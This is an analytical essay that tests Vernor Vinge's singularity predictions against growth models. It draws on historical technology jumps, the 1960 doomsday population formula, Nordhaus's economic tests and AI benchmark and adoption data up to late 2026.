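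In a runaway, the line on a logarithmic chart keeps getting steeper. If a quantity that used to double every year starts doubling every six months, the line bends once, but growth is still exponential.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test for this. It compares the size of a quantity with the amount it gains each year. When the size doubles, the yearly gain changes by a factor of 2^p, and the number p shows what kind of growth it is:

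- If p = 1, growth is exponential. A quantity of 100 that gains 10 a year will gain 20 a year when it reaches 200.
- If p is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential. For the curve 1/(10 − t), p is 2, so the yearly gain would rise from 10 to 40.
- If p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential.

In Ord's model, p equals 1 + a − b, so it is greater than 1 exactly when the returns to research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. The proposed test estimates p from a moving window of recent data and checks whether it exceeds 1 by more than the margin of error. It also requires that no physical limit, such as the supply of power, is holding growth back. The main practical difficulty is that p depends on how the growth rate itself changes, so with limited data a few unusual measurements can reverse the result.

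### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how often progress has jumped in the past, and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At that rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the invention is 95 years early.

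They counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and jumps of at least a hundred years as large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have included the new point.

A study of 38 trends found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

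AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found at least one large, robust jump in about a third of the trends it covered, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Katja Grace adds there that 48 of the 63 events behind the jumps were in trends too unclear to make a departure remarkable. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, with a guess that about four would prove large and robust on closer study. So large jumps happen, but most technologies probably never have one.

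Neither of the two AI examples had a substantial jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current wave of AI in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years' results in its image-recognition contest. An invention can evidently transform a field without a dramatic jump in the scores.

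The number of breaks also depends on the growth curve that researchers expect. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if they expect linear or exponential growth, but never if they expect a curve like 1/(10 − t). The same data can therefore fit either repeated breaks or one smooth acceleration.

For Vinge's purposes, a lasting change in the growth rate matters more than a one-time jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, a large change that did not lead to runaway growth.

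### The population formula of 1960

The best-known forecast of infinite growth had a date of Friday, November 13, 2026, three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption that crowding slows the growth of a population, because animals compete for food. They suggested that people might be different. People communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature, and its growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

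N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve has almost the same shape as 1/(10 − t). The formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average.

The predicted date, November 13, 2026, had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. November 13 was the birthday of the physicist Heinz von Foerster, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. Von Foerster wanted to draw attention to population growth. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really expect the population to become infinite.

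According to the formula, the population's doubling time is always about half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the formula's results for the middle of each year with the actual population.

| Year | Actual population | Population from the formula |
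|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 76 billion |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 480 billion |

For three decades the population was slightly ahead of the formula, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the break was visible in the growth rate more than twenty years before it was visible in the total population. The growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and then fell, while under the formula it should have kept rising, to 2.9% by 1993.

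In the formula, p is about 2, so the yearly increase should have grown about fivefold as the population rose from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 8.3 billion now. Instead, the increase fell from about 78 million people a year to 69 million.

### Why the formula failed

Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that technology would keep up with the number of people, and right to reject forecasts of mass starvation. But they wrongly assumed that better living conditions would keep raising population growth. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not considered that people might choose to have smaller families.

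The paper discussed lower birth rates only as something governments would have to bring about. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. China used coercion, but in most countries people chose smaller families.

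The formula's margin of error runs until 2032, so its deadline has not strictly passed. But StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts this year's growth at 0.83%, a rate at which the population would take 84 years to double. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The good fit to two thousand years of data was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three would have been using a curve that has to reach infinity on some date, so the shrinking margins don't show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the formula also fits reasonably well with a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Extending the original version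 backward puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) treats the formula as a description of a real feedback loop that stopped working. More people had more ideas, better technology supported more people, and growth sped up. In the 1960s technology kept improving, but populations stopped growing faster in response. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without population growth. If so, the failure of 1960 does not rule out an AI runaway, though it does show that a feedback loop can run for centuries and then stop when one unmonitored link fails.

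### A later date for infinity

Vinge's reference list for a September 2005 talk includes a more elaborate forecast of the same kind. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population, world output and share prices had all grown faster than exponentially, consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Vinge described this as strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

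The agreement is less impressive than it looks because world output is the number of people multiplied by what each produces, so it is bound to follow population to some extent. The date is also hard to pin down. Simple fits gave 2078 for population, and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indexes. Johansen and Sornette got their narrower range by fitting a curve with waves that become shorter as the date approaches, but they acknowledged that an extra adjustable quantity will certainly improve a fit.

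"Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices" (2001) treats its forecast date, around 2052, as a sign of an abrupt change to a different kind of growth, not as a point where anything becomes infinite. It suggests that the change may already have begun, since the population growth rate peaked in 1970. This makes the forecast difficult to refute, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support it.

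Vinge preferred to imagine several futures and watch for symptoms of each, rather than rely on curves like these. In an April talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) advised programmers not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers were about to cause a large and lasting acceleration in economic growth. He built a model to work out what the approach of such an event would look like.

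The model depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines as machines become cheaper. If it is below 1, the share going to workers grows, because the work that only people can do limits total output.

Robin Hanson describes a typical run of the model in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers, and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because the part that improves quickly makes up a rising share of the economy.

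A rough calculation shows how slow this is. With an elasticity of 1.25, each doubling of what the machines can do raises their income relative to the workers' by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the machines' owners start with a third of all income, that ratio has to rise 18-fold for them to reach 90%, which takes about 21 doublings. If what the machines can do grows by 10% a year, this takes about 150 years, although investment in more machines would shorten it.

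Nordhaus derived six predictions that can be checked against economic statistics, and Hanson reported that the data contradicted four of them. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the published version, gives two examples. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should approach 100%, but workers in rich countries still receive more than half of income. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100.

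His data predate current AI systems, so the tests need repeating. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data as they produce things, and the data make their machines better at particular tasks. If the firms also keep investing in machines, output can become infinite in a finite time. This can happen even if extra data help less and less. It can also happen if machines and workers are poor substitutes in the economy as a whole, because a machine can completely replace a person at any single task. If the model is right, weak substitution in past statistics would do little to rule out such growth in the future.

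The tests are most useful for detecting a change in the whole economy. They would probably detect the event Vinge defined late, because a superhuman mind could exist for some time before it affected national statistics.

### Vinge's dates and Sterling's criticism

In 1993, Vinge said he believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a model far worse than human experts at choosing experiments, so the first forecast was wrong. The second has held so far, since no such intelligence arrived before 2005 and 2030 is still four years away.

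In June 2004, when the earliest of these dates was near, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling criticized the idea in a talk at the Long Now Foundation. He called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" and said that, like most such notions, it was showing its age. He argued that the world was still intelligible and that computer networks had improved wildly but water networks had not. Vinge's phrase about a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed, sounded to him like the present.

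Sterling also thought the argument depended on intelligence, which nobody had defined. Without a definition, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". Von Foerster's formula literally divides by zero in November 2026. Vinge never claimed that anything would become infinite, but the complaint about definitions still applies to him. He required a mind to surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension without listing the dimensions or explaining how to measure them.

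Sterling compared the singularity to the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses, which had all seemed likely to change everything, then became ordinary problems or faded. He expected that if a singularity came, there would be several, on different schedules, and that people living through them would find most things banal. The comparisons are entertaining but weak, since none of the three could improve itself. His remark that the singularity had "no business model" has held up worst, because companies now pay for AI on a very large scale. His point about water networks has held up better, since people still adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it.

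### The signs Vinge chose

In 1998, Vinge suggested several symptoms that would help show whether a singularity was coming. He thought the best was a change in how people write software. He would bet against a singularity if programmers went on specifying exactly what a program should do, but he thought one was likely if they began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches". He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms.

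This was an excellent forecast. AlexNet won its contest fourteen years later, and the strongest AI systems are now all large neural networks that are trained instead of given written rules. In his USENIX talk, Vinge listed "training/teaching" among the ways people might program. He also expected very large projects with vague specifications, whose customers were sure they would know success when they saw it. He thought software would waste so much computing power that the worst programs of 2005 would seem efficient by comparison. These predictions describe today's AI models fairly well.

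He was less clear about how much the sign proves. The use of biological methods shows that programmers have found a way around one obstacle, the difficulty of designing complex software by hand, but not that the new systems will surpass people at everything.

Vinge also proposed watching whether the most effective research organizations stopped being short of scientists and engineers. This has partly happened. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and agents that do research cost a few dollars an hour. But those companies still compete hard for human researchers, which they would have little reason to do if the shortage were over.

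Vinge's main sign against a singularity was a series of software disasters. In 2007 he cited huge failed projects at the FBI, the tax authorities and air traffic control. Such failures continue. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. But Vinge had warned that some disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

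They would mean more if demand for better hardware also fell, as in the "Age of Failed Dreams" that Vinge imagined. Demand has risen instead. AI companies buy chips by the million because their software improves with more of them.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge explained a possible failure with Murphy's Counterpoint, his imaginary rule that each doubling of hardware power adds only the same amount to software performance.

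This rule would not by itself keep machines below human level. If hardware doubles at regular intervals, equal gains per doubling produce steady progress. Suppose each doubling of a computer's speed adds 50 points to a chess program's rating, and speed doubles every two years. The program gains 25 points a year and climbs from an average club player's 1,700 to a world champion's 2,850 in 46 years. The rule prevents superhuman machines only if hardware stops improving before machines surpass humans. But it would make a runaway much less likely, because each further step would need twice as much hardware as the one before.

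Today's AI models follow a similar rule when their methods stay the same. During pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and perplexity expresses the same measure in another form. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Under the standard scaling laws, which researchers derived from earlier models, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about the same percentage, so equal steps again require multiplying the hardware.

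On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measured how well its models predicted unseen code from the company's own software. METR calculated from the data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to METR, the standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

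This is the clearest bend in any measure of AI so far, and it counts against Murphy's Counterpoint, because the simplest explanation is that OpenAI found better methods, not just more hardware. It also fits the trend in models' skill at choosing experiments, which began to improve faster in December 2025. But both faster trends are less than a year old. The loss data come from one company's models and one kind of text, and a model might get better at predicting a company's code without improving as quickly at other things.

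The change would not yet count as a substantial jump under AI Impacts' criteria. About ten months at seven times the old rate equals almost six years of earlier progress, so the loss is about five years ahead of its trend. At the same pace it would be ten years ahead by late 2027. Even then it might not count, because the survey compares each new result with the one just before it, and frequent small improvements never produce a large gap. The survey's method could therefore miss a soft takeoff entirely, although it is good at finding a hard one.

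One bend does not show that p is above 1 either, because the loss might continue to fall at the new rate or return to the old one. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. If AI made those advances and the rate rose again as a result, that would be much better evidence of a runaway than the first bend.

### From benchmarks to jobs

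The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work closer to ordinary jobs. It gives them freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model and about 21% for two other leading models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

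This may look like a sudden break only because test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a steep middle and a flat end. The success rate rose about 27-fold in that year, from about 2.6% to roughly 70%. If it had also risen 27-fold the year before, the best agent of late 2024 would have completed about one project in a thousand, and the improvement would have been too small to notice. The index shows that agents' ability to do paid work has risen very quickly, but it is too new to show whether progress sped up.

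Businesses have changed much more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

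These figures fit Max More's view that businesses are slow to reorganize around new technology. Nordhaus's tests would also lead us to expect such figures if no economic singularity were close. But they are poor evidence about the pace of AI research, because a company can ignore a new model for years while the model's makers use it every day.

Vinge's remaining sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", meaning that lost jobs would not reappear in other industries. The evidence for this is thin. Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in the fall of 2026, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, an October report in Business Standard. Press coverage links the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. But enrollment reflects students' expectations rather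 than unemployment, and many of these students have presumably chosen other subjects because they expect to find jobs there. Even a sharp rise in unemployment would need to last for years before anyone could call it persistent, so this sign would probably appear too late to serve as a warning.

### Current AI against Vinge's definition

The singularity has not happened by the strict 2007 definition, which requires AI to surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. A model that fails to match a professional on 59% of freelance projects does not meet that standard. The leading models have also done little or no better than chance at predicting which safety research proposals experts would prefer.

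The 1993 definition requires only greater-than-human intelligence, and whether AI has met it is a closer question. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. Someone could reasonably describe that as greater-than-human ability in mathematics. But Deep Blue already had greater-than-human ability at chess in 1997, and nobody dates the singularity to that match. Mathematics is a far larger field than chess, and AI models are now strong in many others as well, so the two cases differ in breadth, though Vinge never specified how much breadth would be enough.

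His claim that progress would become harder to understand has more support. The Riemann proof is the best example, though mathematicians understood exactly what had been proved on the day it appeared.

Whether Vinge's forecast holds depends on the next four years. If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose another 27-fold, the best score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. AI would then be roughly as reliable as ordinary professionals at freelance projects. Vinge's definition also requires it to outdo the best people, including at work that no client has ordered and no test can score.
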